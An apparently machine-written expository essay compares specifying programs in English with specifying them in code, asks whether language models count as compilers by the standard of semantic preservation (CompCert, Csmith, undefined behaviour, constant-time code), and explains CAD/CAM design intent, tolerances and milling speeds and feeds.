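The derivation starts with the person's idea, which leads to a description in words, from which a language model produces a result. Information about the idea can get lost at each stage, but no stage can add any. If the result must share σ bits with the idea, the description must contain at least σ bits about it. Putting them into everyday language adds the translation gap, so

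length in words ≥ σ + Δ.

Code, in this account, always describes one exact result, however little the person cares about. Its average length is therefore

length in code = H + R.

Words can be shorter only if σ + Δ < H + R. Rearranging gives the threshold

σ* = H + R − Δ.

Words cannot be shorter than code when σ is at or above σ*. They may be shorter when σ is below σ*, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because σ + Δ is only a minimum.

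With invented values of H = 1,000, R = 100 and Δ = 300, code takes 1,100 bits and the threshold is 1,000 + 100 − 300 = 800. If Δ is 50, the threshold rises to 1,050. Since σ cannot exceed 1,000, no task can reach that threshold and there is no crossover.

| Translation gap Δ | Specificity σ | Minimum length in words | Length in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 500 | 1,100 |
| 300 | 900 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
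| 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,100 |

Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is meaningful only when R is smaller than Δ. They expect this to be the usual case because people design formal languages for particular subjects.

Their example is a colour image of 250 × 250 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values of 8 bits each, so the image takes 250 × 250 × 3 × 8 = 1,500,000 bits. A character from a 32-character alphabet carries at most 5 bits, so a description that could pick out any such image would need 300,000 characters, about as many as a novel. They concede that the images people want form a much smaller set.

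This example shows how large H can be, but not that words are worse than a formal language, since an uncompressed image file also takes 1,500,000 bits. The theorem's argument against words depends entirely on Δ, which the example does not measure.

### A charge for saying nothing

The lower bound for words cannot be right when σ = 0. Any result is then acceptable, so the person needn't say anything, but the bound is still Δ, which is 300 bits in the invented example.

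The step that adds the gap is the problem, because Δ is defined for complete descriptions of exact results, but the proof adds all of it to descriptions that may be partial. In the workshop, the gap is 0.25 bits for a customer who names one exact finish, about 0.21 bits for one who cares only whether the finish is among the two common ones or the two rare ones, and zero for one who doesn't care. Grouping results can shrink the gap but never enlarge it.

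One fix is to replace Δ with a gap that grows from 0 to Δ as σ grows from 0 to H. If the gap grows in proportion to σ, a specification in words needs at least 1.3σ bits in the invented example, and this minimum reaches the code's 1,100 bits at a σ of about 846 instead of 800. There is still a crossover, because the two bounds agree for a task that requires one exact result, but its position depends on how the gap grows, which nobody has measured.

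### Redundancy in code and in English

A programming language with an R of 100 for an H of 1,000 would be remarkably compact. Compression gives a better estimate of the real proportions, because a compressor removes redundancy and the size of its output is an upper bound on the entropy. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports that source code compresses from eight bits per byte to between 3.76 and 1.54, depending on the method. At 1.54, a program with 1,000 bits of content takes up about 5,200 bits, so R is about 4,200. With Δ still at 300, the threshold would be 4,900, far above any value σ can take.

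That comparison is unfair to code, because it uses the full length of a real program but the shortest possible length of an English description. Wagner and colleagues point out that English is redundant too. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that compressors built on language models can compress Wikipedia text to 0.85 bits per byte. Suppose English were as redundant as code, with 5.2 bits of text for each bit of content. The English description would then have a length of at least 5.2 × (σ + 300), which equals 5,200 when σ = 700, and there is a crossover again.

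English may be less redundant than code. According to *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), Hindle and colleagues found in 2012 that simple statistical models predict code better than ordinary text. Nardone and Ferragina (2026), in *LLM-based Source Code Compression via Thresholded Symbol Ranking*, tested 30 language models as compressors and also found that they shrink source code more than natural language. If code is more redundant, the threshold is higher and natural language does better than the formula with R = 100 suggests.

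These measurements give only an upper bound on H. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports that its models' average error in predicting the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model. According to the post, nobody knows the inherent entropy of the data. Each time a better model lowers the error, some of what had looked like content turns out to be redundancy.

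Redundancy can also help catch mistakes. In Dijkstra's account, machine code was risky because it lacked redundancy. A programmer who declares that a variable holds a date adds text that a tool better at guessing could have done without, but gets a warning if they assign a price to that variable.

### Length, effort and repeated attempts

Counting the bits in a specification also leaves out the work of deciding what to write. Lamport's changes to the graph algorithm looked simple but took him a day. The marathon organiser's formula is short, but whoever writes it has to know that 1.6 isn't accurate enough.

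Wagner and colleagues remark that formal languages take learning and concentration, which may raise the threshold but "should not eliminate the crossover". Under their own formula, however, it can. If the extra effort of writing code is worth K bits, the threshold becomes H + R + K − Δ, which exceeds H whenever K > Δ − R. In the invented example, Δ − R is 200 bits. An experienced programmer has already put in most of this effort and can spread it over years of work. For a shop owner who would have to learn Python to write one program, K is so large that the crossover is practically out of reach.

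They also note that the theorem assumes a single attempt. The model may guess wrong, or the person may notice a new preference on seeing the result, and each correction adds to the length of the description. A task with σ = 600 takes at least 900 bits to describe in words, compared with 1,100 in code. One round of corrections that takes 250 bits raises the minimum for words to 1,150, which is more than the code takes.

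Correcting a model's output can take less writing than specifying everything at the start. Marc Brooker (2025) describes specification as a loop in which a developer and a model build up context together, and considers it much richer than programming by a single English description. "Make the second button blue" can be short because there is already a second button. A person who had to anticipate every such choice in the first message would write far more, mostly about things the model would have gotten right anyway. Whether the loop saves effort depends on how often the model makes good choices and how easily the person can spot bad ones.

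### Shared context and libraries

The theorem assumes that the model learns about the idea only through the words. Real models have other sources of information. A coding agent can read the existing program, and an assistant may have last week's conversation. If these show that the company keeps all its files in the EU, the request needn't mention it.

Context can also shrink the translation gap. Suppose everyday English had to reserve half of its naming capacity for subjects other than surface finishes. Each finish would need a name one bit longer, and the workshop's gap would grow from 0.25 to 1.25 bits. Wagner and colleagues prove more generally that a language covering more varied subjects has a larger gap on average. But once a conversation is about finishes, their names no longer need the extra bit.

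Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, gave language models increasingly long stretches of English and measured how many bits the next piece of text took to encode. For web pages, the number was still falling after about 10,000 characters, so even text that far back helped shorten the encoding.

Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, therefore measures a request relative to a particular model. In the simplest version, if the model produces result z with probability P(z) unaided and P(z | p) when given prompt p, the prompt is worth

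log₂ [P(z | p)/P(z)] bits.

A hint that raises the probability from 1/1,024 to 1/2 is worth 9 bits, whatever its length. Pass notes that a short hint can be decisive and a long prompt useless or harmful. The measure also implies that the same prompt is worth less to a model that would probably have found the result anyway. This is in tension with the claim by Wagner and colleagues that the translation gap persists however capable models become. Even if it does, the number of bits that a person has to supply can still fall.

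Libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, let programs in formal languages leave out details, much as context does for English. Wagner and colleagues give "make a bar chart of sales data" as a request that suits natural language. With a charting library, the program may be little more than bar(sales), which is shorter than the English. The library supplies the colours, axis labels and bar widths.

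That one-line program also conflicts with the assumption that code must always give a complete description. So do the test suites in Wayne's essay and database queries, which specify the rows to return but leave the join order open. A formal language can describe either a single result or a set of acceptable ones. The theorem compares partial descriptions in English with complete descriptions in code, but a partial description in a formal language might be better than both.

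In *VeriContest*, every language model wrote correct code less often from a formal specification alone than from English. Adding English to the formal specification raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 77.44% to 84.49%, but adding the formal specification to the English lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 95.43% to 80.62%. The proposed explanation is that models were trained on far more programming problems in English than formal specifications paired with code. If so, the disadvantage comes from training and may not last.

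### Using both

A task rarely has the same specificity throughout. Split the invented example with Δ = 300 into two equal parts, each with H = 500, R = 50 and Δ = 150. The person cares little about the first part (σ = 100) and wants exactly one result for the second (σ = 500). Assuming that the words are as short as the theorem allows, the costs are:

| Part | In words | In code |
|---|---|---|
| First, σ = 100 | 250 | 550 |
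| Second, σ = 500 | 650 | 550 |
| Both | 900 | 1,100 |

Using words for the first part and code for the second takes 250 + 550 = 800 bits, fewer than either language alone. Wagner and colleagues recommend such mixtures. This recommendation depends much less on the doubtful steps in their proof than the exact threshold does, because it requires only that words take fewer bits for some parts of a task and code takes fewer for others.

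Symphony's specification already mixes natural and formal language. The retry formula that Gonzalez criticizes is shorter and clearer than a prose version would be. The stronger complaint is that people who advertise such a document as a replacement for code don't mention how much code it contains.

Specifications written in English may come to need the same care as programs. In Shape of Code's *Specification based programming*, Derek Jones imagines developers who keep the specification, fix bugs by editing it, and regenerate the program after each change. Jones expects specifications to grow large, complicated and badly organised, just as source code does, and suggests that people may invent controlled forms of English to reduce ambiguity. If the model generates faulty code, developers would have to work around the mistake in the specification, as programmers already work around compiler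 bugs.

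## What a compiler preserves, and whether a language model is one

Programmers rarely have to work around compiler bugs, and most never read the machine instructions that their compilers produce. Some writers call language models the next kind of compiler, and expect people to stop reading the code that models write. Whether that would be wise depends on why programmers can safely leave a compiler's output unread.

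### From one line to machine instructions

Suppose a function adds two whole numbers with the line res = x + y. In *Advent of Compiler Optimisations*, a post on a Fortran forum, three different compilers turn that line into the same two instructions:

```
mov eax, DWORD PTR [rsi]
add eax, DWORD PTR [rdi]
```

The registers eax, rsi and rdi are small storage slots inside the processor. Here rdi holds the memory address of x, and rsi holds the memory address of y. The mov instruction copies y into eax, and the add instruction adds x to eax.

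The source line doesn't specify registers, addresses or which number to load first, so the compiler has to supply them. Some of these choices are fixed. *Compiler Optimization in a Language you Can Understand* explains that a function must leave a whole-number result in eax, because the code that called it reads the result from there. The compiler has more freedom in choosing instructions. *Addressing the adding situation* (Godbolt, 2025) gives a C++ example that adds two numbers, x and y, which are already in registers. The compiler uses lea, an instruction intended for calculating memory addresses, which can put the sum in a third register and leave x and y intact for later.

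Different compilers also make different choices. In *Clang and GCC add Smis showdown*, two widely used C compilers, GCC and Clang (part of the LLVM project), translate a slightly longer function. GCC adds the numbers once and copies the result, while Clang does the same addition twice.

Compilers can even replace the programmer's method. *When compilers surprise you* (Godbolt, 2025) shows a loop that adds up the whole numbers below v. The compiler removes the loop and calculates v(v − 1)/2 instead. For v = 1,000, one multiplication replaces about a thousand additions, and the answer is still 499,500.

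The programmer can ignore all these choices for the same reason that the accountant could ignore join order: every option gives the same answer.

### Semantic preservation

The general form of this promise is semantic preservation. CompCert's *Context and motivations* defines it for CompCert, a C compiler for critical embedded software: every observable behaviour of the compiled program must be one of the possible observable behaviours of the source program. If Beh(P) is the set of behaviours that program P can show, S is the source and C is the compiled code, then

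Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(S).

This is the same subset relation as refinement. The compiled program may have fewer behaviours than the source, because some languages leave choices open. For instance, C does not specify whether f or g runs first in f() + g(). If f prints A and g prints B, the source allows both AB and BA, and the compiler may produce a program that always prints AB.

Observable behaviour covers input and output, access to certain variables that may correspond to hardware, and whether the program finishes, fails or runs forever. It does not include running time or memory use. The compiler is guaranteed to preserve this behaviour only if the source program never performs an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array, as Leroy states explicitly in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*.

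CompCert's developers proved that their compiler has this property, using the proof assistant Coq to check every step. The compiler translates the program in a series of passes, each into a slightly lower-level language. For example, one pass selects instructions and another assigns registers. They proved each pass correct separately. If the first pass gives Beh(I) ⊆ Beh(S) for some intermediate program I, and the second gives Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(I), then Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(S).

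Determinism makes it easier to prove that a compiler preserves a program's behaviour. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) explains that it is often hard to show that the source allows everything the compiled program does, and easier to show that the compiled program can do whatever the source does. If the compiled program is deterministic, it has only one behaviour, so that behaviour must be the source's.

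Leroy points out that a useless compiler, one that rejects every program, would still count as verified under the theorem because it never produces wrong code.

### What random testing found

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested how well compilers preserve a program's behaviour in practice. Its tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard and do not depend on any choice the standard leaves open, so each program has only one correct output. Users compile each program with several compilers, run the compiled versions and compare their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, usually one in the minority.

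"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

In CompCert, they found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in a part of the compiler that its developers had not yet verified. In another case, CompCert generated code that reserved 44,432 bytes of memory with an instruction whose 16-bit field could not hold so large a number. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the error. CompCert's mathematical description of the processor had omitted the limit, so the proof did not cover it. As with the lift's stopping distance, the reasoning was sound but a fact about the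 machine was missing.

In about six years of processor time, the random testing tool Csmith found none of the optimiser bugs in CompCert that it had found in every other compiler it tested. This is good evidence that CompCert's correctness proof made a difference, although random testing cannot show that no bugs remain. By CompCert's own estimate, the proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms. The parts it doesn't cover include the linking of the finished program.

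### Reliable mistakes and random correct answers

The faulty version of GCC was deterministic for that function, but not faithful. It gave the same wrong answer at every optimisation setting, and running it again would not have helped.

A compiler can preserve a program's meaning without being deterministic. Suppose a compiler chose at random between the instructions `lea` and `add` each time it compiled a sum. Compiling the same file twice would probably produce different machine code, but both programs would compute the same sums.

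Determinism lets an engineer reproduce a reported fault and lets a company rebuild the same program it tested. But people who upgrade a compiler or switch from GCC to Clang already accept different machine instructions for the same source. They can do so because the language standard limits what those instructions may do.

### Undefined behaviour

Semantic preservation does not protect a C program that performs an undefined operation, such as adding 1 to the largest number a signed integer variable can hold (2,147,483,647 for 32 bits). Yang and colleagues observed that several compilers treated x + 1 > x as always true, while also evaluating 2,147,483,647 + 1 as −2,147,483,648. The C standard allows both of these contradictory results because it places no requirements on a program that overflows a signed integer.

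This can turn a small oversight into a security hole. Yang and colleagues describe a case from Google's Native Client, software for running untrusted code safely. After a routine code cleanup, one expression shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places. C leaves such a shift undefined, which allowed the compiler to reduce a safety check to an instruction that did nothing. The programmers' intent was obvious, but they had not expressed it in a form the compiler was required to preserve.

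### Constant-time code

Cryptographic code can lose an important property when compiled, even if the source has no undefined behaviour. Suppose a program must return x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. With an ordinary "if", the processor follows a different path in each case, and an attacker who can time the program many times may learn the bit.

Cryptographers therefore use arithmetic that runs the same instructions either way. The program creates a mask that is all ones if the secret bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0, then calculates

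(x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask).

With x = 1010, y = 0110 and a mask of 1111, the result is 1010 OR 0000 = 1010, which is x. A mask of 0000 gives 0110, which is y. Programmers call code like this constant-time because its running time does not depend on the secret.

A compiler may undo the precaution. *Constant-Time Coding Support*, a proposal to LLVM's developers from the security company Trail of Bits, describes how this happens. One pass replaces the mask arithmetic with a simpler choice between two values. A later pass may turn that choice into a conditional move, an instruction that takes the same time whichever value it picks. Another pass may then replace the conditional move with a jump, which brings the leak back. The returned value is correct at every stage, and the compiler does not have to preserve running time because it is not part of observable behaviour.

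In *Breaking Bad* (2024), Schneider, Lain and colleagues looked for this problem in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. They compiled the libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM for six types of processor and ran 44,604 experiments. They used an emulator that fixed all other sources of randomness, so any change in a program's path or memory accesses when the secret key changed was due to the key. They found that compilers had introduced operations that depended on the secret on every type of processor and at every optimisation level. Some were in code whose source had been formally proved free of such leaks. They did not judge how serious each case was, and some may be impossible to exploit.

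Trail of Bits' remedy lets programmers state the requirement. *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes an operation, `__builtin_ct_select`, which takes a condition and two values and returns one of the values. The compiler carries a marker through every pass so that no optimisation turns the selection into a jump. It then emits a suitable instruction where the processor has one, and mask arithmetic otherwise. In early tests, the operation preserved constant-time behaviour at every optimisation level, with little loss of speed for most cryptographic work.

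The extension covers only leaks through branching. Some reviewers wanted a "secret" data type instead, so the compiler could also reject unsafe operations that programmers wrote by mistake. The extension was still under review in May 2026, and the release notes for LLVM 23.1.0 do not list it among the changes to LLVM's intermediate language.

### The case for calling a model a compiler

Vivek Haldar made the comparison in *LLMs are compilers*, which cites posts from early 2023. Compilers let programmers move from assembly language to languages such as C++, and Haldar sees the move from C++ to English as the next step. One of his examples is a study in which GitHub's Copilot solved half of a set of introductory programming problems from their descriptions. Rewording the descriptions of the remaining problems raised the total to 80%. Haldar predicted that models would eventually become as reliable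 as compilers. Models have improved greatly since then, as the *VeriContest* results show, though on problems whose descriptions leave little unspecified.

*(Verifiable) AI is a Compiler* (2025) treats the model as one stage in a longer toolchain, since an ordinary compiler still translates the model's code into machine instructions. Hazy Research's *Retire the Abstractions* (2026) describes agents that write code for graphics processors as a "compiler" for vague instructions. Hazy Research's engineers still made the expert decisions, such as which low-level instructions to use and how to divide up the work, but telling an agent was an easier way to express them.

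The usual objection to calling a language model a compiler is that compilers are deterministic and models are not. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* reports the argument that programmers need a "repository of determinism", a level at which they can state exactly what they want and rely on the tools below. Haldar calls the objection "not even wrong" in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, because engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Computers already contain unpredictable processes, such as garbage collection, which frees unused memory at times programmers can't easily foresee. Developers can deal with unreliable models by writing clear specifications, testing the code and correcting it.

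Haldar is right that randomness alone doesn't disqualify a translator, as the coin-tossing compiler shows. But garbage collection is a poor comparison, because it affects when the computer frees memory and not what the program calculates, while a model's random choices can change the result.

Testing is a better answer. John Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, tried it on a C compiler that Anthropic's model Claude had written. In an earlier test, that compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs. Regehr found more failures with a tool similar to Csmith, shrank each failing program to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, overnight runs of about 200,000 programs with each tool found no more mistranslations. Regehr expects that other bugs remain in parts of C the tools don't cover.

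Unreliable authors, checked by a strict test, had produced a much more reliable compiler. But the test worked because the C standard determines the right answer, and GCC and LLVM were available for comparison. Codex went badly wrong once, when Regehr accidentally gave it a program with undefined behaviour, which has no right answer.

### The case against

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) argues that language models lack both determinism and semantic preservation. A model asked to "add error handling" might catch exceptions, check inputs, return error codes or write to a log, and choose differently each time.

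Trail of Bits also tested a source with a precise meaning, a C function that returns n + 1. Three leading models translated it into Python, and all three wrote a function that returns n + 1. Python integers can grow without limit, but C integers can overflow, so Trail of Bits concludes that the meaning changed. By CompCert's definition, however, the translation is faithful. The functions agree whenever the C version doesn't overflow, and when it does, C allows any result, including Python's. The original programmer may have relied on one compiler's treatment of overflow, but another C compiler could have broken that program too.

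In a stronger example, a user asked Claude to help with a crash in Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that detects copied code. Claude blamed a recursive function, one that calls itself, and rewrote it. This stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. The real cause was two file names that differed only in capitalisation, which the user's computer could not tell apart. Vendetect's tests failed on the new version, so Haldar's remedy would have caught the mistake, but only because someone had already written down what the tool should do.

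Better models will make fewer such errors, but they will still have to fill gaps. If someone asked for a service that moves money between accounts without letting any balance go negative, even a model that always returned a reasonable program fitting the request would have to decide whether to reject an oversized transfer, delay it or send part of it. Such a model would be a compiler in the loose sense that it turns a description into a working program. Treating it as one could still be unwise, because people who get a plausible program from a vague request have less reason to work out what they want and may not notice which decisions the model made for them.

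Trust also accumulates differently for compilers and language models. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, describes production compilers as artifacts of a software community. When GCC's developers fix a bug that Csmith found, everyone who upgrades benefits, whereas correcting one generated program doesn't help the next person who makes the same request.

### What would a model have to preserve?

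Making a model deterministic would not settle the dispute, because removing the randomness from how it picks tokens would only make it repeat the same guess every time. The model itself does not have to be trustworthy. Leroy shows that an unverified compiler gives as strong a guarantee as a verified one if a verified checker approves each output. But the checker has to compare the output with the meaning of the source, and English has no agreed semantics to define that meaning.

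In the formula Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(S), the set Beh(S) is well defined when S is a C program without undefined behaviour. When S is a request in English, Beh(S) has two obvious definitions. If it includes everything the words literally permit, a program can satisfy the formula and still be useless to the person who asked for it. If it includes only what that person would accept, no standard or reference program can settle whether the model's program satisfies the formula.

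A language model is much more like a compiler when it starts from code. If someone asks it to translate a program into another language, or to make the program faster without changing its results, the original program determines most of what the new one must do.

Even Csmith's voting method doesn't work for English requests. When three compilers translate the same valid C program and one result differs from the other two, the compiler that produced it almost certainly has a bug. But if three language models write programs for Lahiri's ambiguous instruction to remove duplicates from a list, and one program implements a different interpretation from the other two, it may be the only one that does what the user meant.

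## From drawing to machined part: CAD and CAM

A finished drawing of a bracket can settle arguments that a request in English cannot, because an inspector can check the part against the drawing's dimensions. Computer-aided design (CAD) software helps turn the request into a drawing by building a model of the shape. Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software helps turn the design into cut metal. It uses the model to plan a toolpath, the route a cutting tool follows, and converts it into G-code, the instructions that a computer-controlled milling machine carries out. These programs follow fixed rules, but people make choices at every step.

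Suppose the aluminium bracket is a plate 100 mm wide, 60 mm deep and 12 mm thick. It has a 40 × 30 mm pocket, 8 mm deep, in the middle and a 6.6 mm bolt hole near each end.

### Sketches, features and solids

The designer starts with a sketch, a flat drawing whose lines need only be roughly in the right place. They add dimensions, such as a length of 100 mm, and constraints, such as making two lines parallel. A constraint solver finds positions for the lines that satisfy all the dimensions and constraints. The solver also adjusts the rest of the sketch whenever someone changes a dimension, as *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (2025) explains.

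A rectangle has four corners with two coordinates each, so the solver has eight unknowns. Constraining two sides to be horizontal and two to be vertical removes four of them, because each constraint makes two coordinates equal. Setting the width and depth removes two more, and fixing the position of one corner removes the last two.

A sketch with the right number of constraints may still have several solutions. Suppose the corners at one end of the plate are 60 mm apart, and the designer places a hole 50 mm from each. The hole's centre must be √(50² − 30²) = 40 mm from that end, but it could be inside the plate or in the empty space beyond it. Ten independent choices like this would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements. *A note on solid modeling* (Zou, 2023) reports that commercial software mostly chooses between solutions by rule, because there is no systematic way to find the one the user wants.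 For example, a solver might choose the solution closest to the rough sketch.

The designer then uses sketches to make features. Extruding the large rectangle by 12 mm produces the plate, and subtracting a smaller block produces the pocket. The software saves these steps in order as a feature history and reruns them when someone changes a dimension.

The result is a solid model, which records the part's faces and how they join. Since the model distinguishes inside from outside, the software can calculate the bracket's volume:

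100 × 60 × 12 − 40 × 30 × 8 − 2π × 3.3² × 12 ≈ 61,600 mm³.

In aluminium that weighs about 166 g.

### Design intent

A CAD model also determines what happens to the shape when someone changes it. Otey, Company and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Design Intent Concept in the Context of Mechanical CAD Education*, quote the software company SolidWorks, which defines design intent as how a "model behaves when dimensions are modified". Here are three ways to position the bracket's holes, measured in millimetres from the left end:

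| Rule in the model | Holes at width 100 | Holes at width 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure both holes from the left end | 10 and 90 | 10 and 90 |
| Keep each hole 10 mm from its own end | 10 and 90 | 10 and 110 |
| Keep the holes 80 mm apart and centred | 10 and 90 | 20 and 100 |

The three models have the same shape until someone changes the width, so an inspector who measures a 100 mm bracket can't tell which rule the designer used. The second rule makes the wider version useless if the bracket has to fit bolts that are already in a wall 80 mm apart, but it is the only one that works if the bolts have to be close to the ends.

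*From XR Sketches to CAD* (Qi, 2026) argues that software which converts rough sketches into CAD models should preserve both the intended shape and how it should change in later edits. Qi gives the example of a chair sketched with one short leg. Lengthening the leg corrects the shape, but constraining all the legs to equal length also keeps them equal when someone makes the chair taller.

Features can also depend on each other. *A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling* (Cheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an upright plate at the back of a base. If the designer attaches the plate to the base's back face, it moves with that face when the base gets wider. A plate positioned by coordinates looks identical at first but doesn't move with the face.

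The feature history records what the designer did but not why. Otey and colleagues note that it can't show, for instance, why someone extruded a profile instead of rotating it. They cite earlier research finding that 48% of CAD models fail during design exploration. People commonly blame these failures on poor understanding or communication of the designer's intent and reasons, but the figure doesn't show how many had that cause.

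Direct modelling, which Zou dates to about 2010, lets a user drag a face to a new position without working through the history. The software then has to adjust the surrounding faces. Several adjustments may produce a valid solid, but usually only one matches what the user had in mind. The user doesn't specify which one, so programs infer it deterministically. Some use rules written for particular shapes, and others require the solid to change continuously as the face moves.

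### When the software loses a face

When a CAD model changes, the software must find the faces and edges that the model's features depend on. A chamfer, for example, is a bevel along an edge, so the software must be able to identify that edge after the change. *AI+CAD Data Representation Architecture* (2026) explains that industrial CAD software gives the edge a permanent name based on its modelling history, its connections to other parts of the solid, and its geometry. When the software fails to find the right edge or face, this is called the topological naming problem.

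*Topological naming problem*, a help page for the CAD program FreeCAD, describes a stack of three blocks. The designer draws the sketch for each upper block on the top face of the block below. The third sketch refers to the top of the second block by the name FreeCAD gave it, Face13. The designer then edits the second block so that part of it overhangs the first. When FreeCAD rebuilds the model, the top becomes Face14 and Face13 is now a face on the side. The third sketch is still attached to Face13, so it turns sideways and its block comes away from the stack.

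FreeCAD reports an error here because the blocks must form one connected solid. If the third block had still touched the second, the model could have been valid but wrong, and rebuilding it would have produced the same mistake every time.

The designer can avoid the problem by attaching the third sketch to a datum plane, an imaginary flat surface at a chosen height. But if the second block later becomes 5 mm taller, a plane at a fixed height will not rise with it, so the designer has to link the two heights or remember to move the plane.

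FreeCAD 1.0 records which faces, edges and corners each operation modifies, creates or deletes. With this record, the program can usually detect a broken reference and sometimes suggest a replacement. It repairs the reference automatically only when confidence in the result is high, because the designer might have to search the whole model to find a wrong repair. Similarly, if the edge that a feature needs is missing or ambiguous, *HistCAD* (2026), a format for storing feature histories, leaves the reference unresolved and does not run the feature.

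Some cases remain ambiguous even with better records. If the designer cuts a slot all the way across a block, the block's top face becomes two faces, and a sketch attached to the original face could belong on either. Zou writes that industry methods still rely partly on ad hoc rules and have particular trouble with edits that greatly change how the faces connect.

### Tolerances and square corners

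The designer also has to set the tolerances, which depend on what the part must fit. A 6 mm bolt in a 6.6 mm hole can sit up to 0.3 mm off-centre. Two such bolts will fit two such holes if the bolt spacing is within 0.6 mm of the hole spacing. A tolerance of ±0.1 mm on the hole spacing is therefore ample if the bolts are accurately placed. Aerospace and energy parts may need ±0.005 mm, according to *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues, 2025).

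Some shapes are impossible to mill at any tolerance that demands a perfect corner. The designer drew the pocket as a rectangle, but a milling cutter is round. When a cutter of radius r touches two walls at right angles, its centre is r from each wall and r√2 from the corner. The cutter reaches only r from its centre, so it leaves a gap of

r√2 − r ≈ 0.41r

between its edge and the corner. For a 6 mm cutter, r is 3 mm and the gap is 1.24 mm, which stays full of metal. A 1 mm cutter reduces the gap to 0.21 mm but is much slower and more fragile. The join between the wall and the floor can still be square, because a flat-ended cutter can reach it.

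SolidWorks' *Sharp Internal Corners* recommends rounding the corners, preferably with a generous radius so that the machinist can use a larger cutter. If a square object has to fit into the pocket, the machinist can drill a small relief hole at each corner to make room for it. Electrical discharge machining, which removes metal with sparks, can make sharp corners at extra cost.

The machinist can't tell from the drawing which solution is acceptable. Rounded corners are fine if the pocket only saves weight, but if it has to hold a square sensor, the sensor may not fit. The machinist has to ask the designer, who may have drawn square corners only because rectangles are easy to sketch.

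A designer who knows that the workshop uses a 6 mm cutter can still choose a poor corner radius, such as 3 mm. Autodesk (2020), which makes CAD and CAM software, warns that when the corner's radius is too close to the cutter's, the cutter suddenly meets much more metal as it turns the corner. It may then break, or vibrate and spoil the surface. With a 4 mm corner radius, the same cutter can follow a curve instead of turning abruptly.

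### Setups, clamping and the order of work

The machinist next decides how to hold the metal and from which sides to cut it. Each arrangement is called a setup. For this bracket, they could hold the block in a vice, cut the pocket and holes from above, then turn the block over to finish the underside. The machine must then locate the block again, and any error shifts the cuts on the underside relative to those on the first side.

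A cutter may be unable to reach a place that looks accessible. *MillBill* (2026), which describes a machining program, explains that the holder gripping a cutter is much wider than the cutter. If the bracket had an upright flange 30 mm high next to the 8 mm deep pocket, the pocket floor would be 38 mm below the top of the flange. A cutter that sticks out 25 mm from its holder could not reach the floor near the flange without the holder hitting the flange. A longer cutter might reach, but it would bend more.

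CAM software can test for such collisions if someone has described the cutter, holder and vice accurately, but it can't detect a collision with a clamp that is missing from the model.

The order of work matters too. *MillBill* gives the standard sequence: machine the reference surfaces, remove most of the unwanted metal, make the finishing cuts, drill and thread the holes, and remove sharp edges last. But a machinist might do better to drill the bracket's two holes early and bolt the plate down through them, so that no vice blocks the cutter as it goes round the outside.

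### Speeds and feeds

The machinist also has to set the spindle speed, which is how fast the cutter turns. Toolmakers instead recommend a cutting speed, v, the speed of the cutter's edge through the metal in metres per minute. During one turn, the edge of a cutter with a diameter of D millimetres travels πD millimetres. The spindle speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) is therefore

n = 1000v/(πD),

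the formula in Sandvik Coromant's *Formulas and definitions for milling*. A 6 mm cutter needs about 15,900 rpm to reach 300 m/min, but only about 5,300 for 100 m/min.

Choosing v is harder than using the formula. *Milling 101* (2015), a course from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reproduces toolmakers' charts for carbide cutters. The recommended speed for aluminium is 300 m/min in one chart and 900 m/min in another, which is for a different cutter and certain aluminium alloys. The figure for one kind of stainless steel is 80 m/min. The University of Pennsylvania's *Carbide End Mills* gives at least 600 feet per minute (about 183 m/min) for aluminium. Each figure may suit the cutter or workshop it was written for.

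The machine may also be too slow. HKUST lists machines with top speeds of 5,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 24,000 rpm, so only two of them can run a 6 mm cutter at 300 m/min.

The feed, the speed at which the cutter moves through the metal, depends on the spindle speed. If the cutter has z teeth and each tooth should take a bite of f millimetres, the feed is n × z × f. For cutting a slot in 6061, a common aluminium alloy, IMCO's *M233 Series Application Guide* (2019) recommends 244 m/min and 0.072 mm per tooth for a 6 mm cutter with three teeth. That gives about 12,900 rpm and a feed of

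12,900 × 3 × 0.072 ≈ 2,800 mm/min.

At 5,000 rpm, the feed should fall to 1,080 mm/min. If someone lowers the spindle speed but leaves the feed at 2,800 mm/min, each tooth cuts 2,800/(5,000 × 3) ≈ 0.19 mm. That is over two and a half times the recommended amount and may break the cutter.

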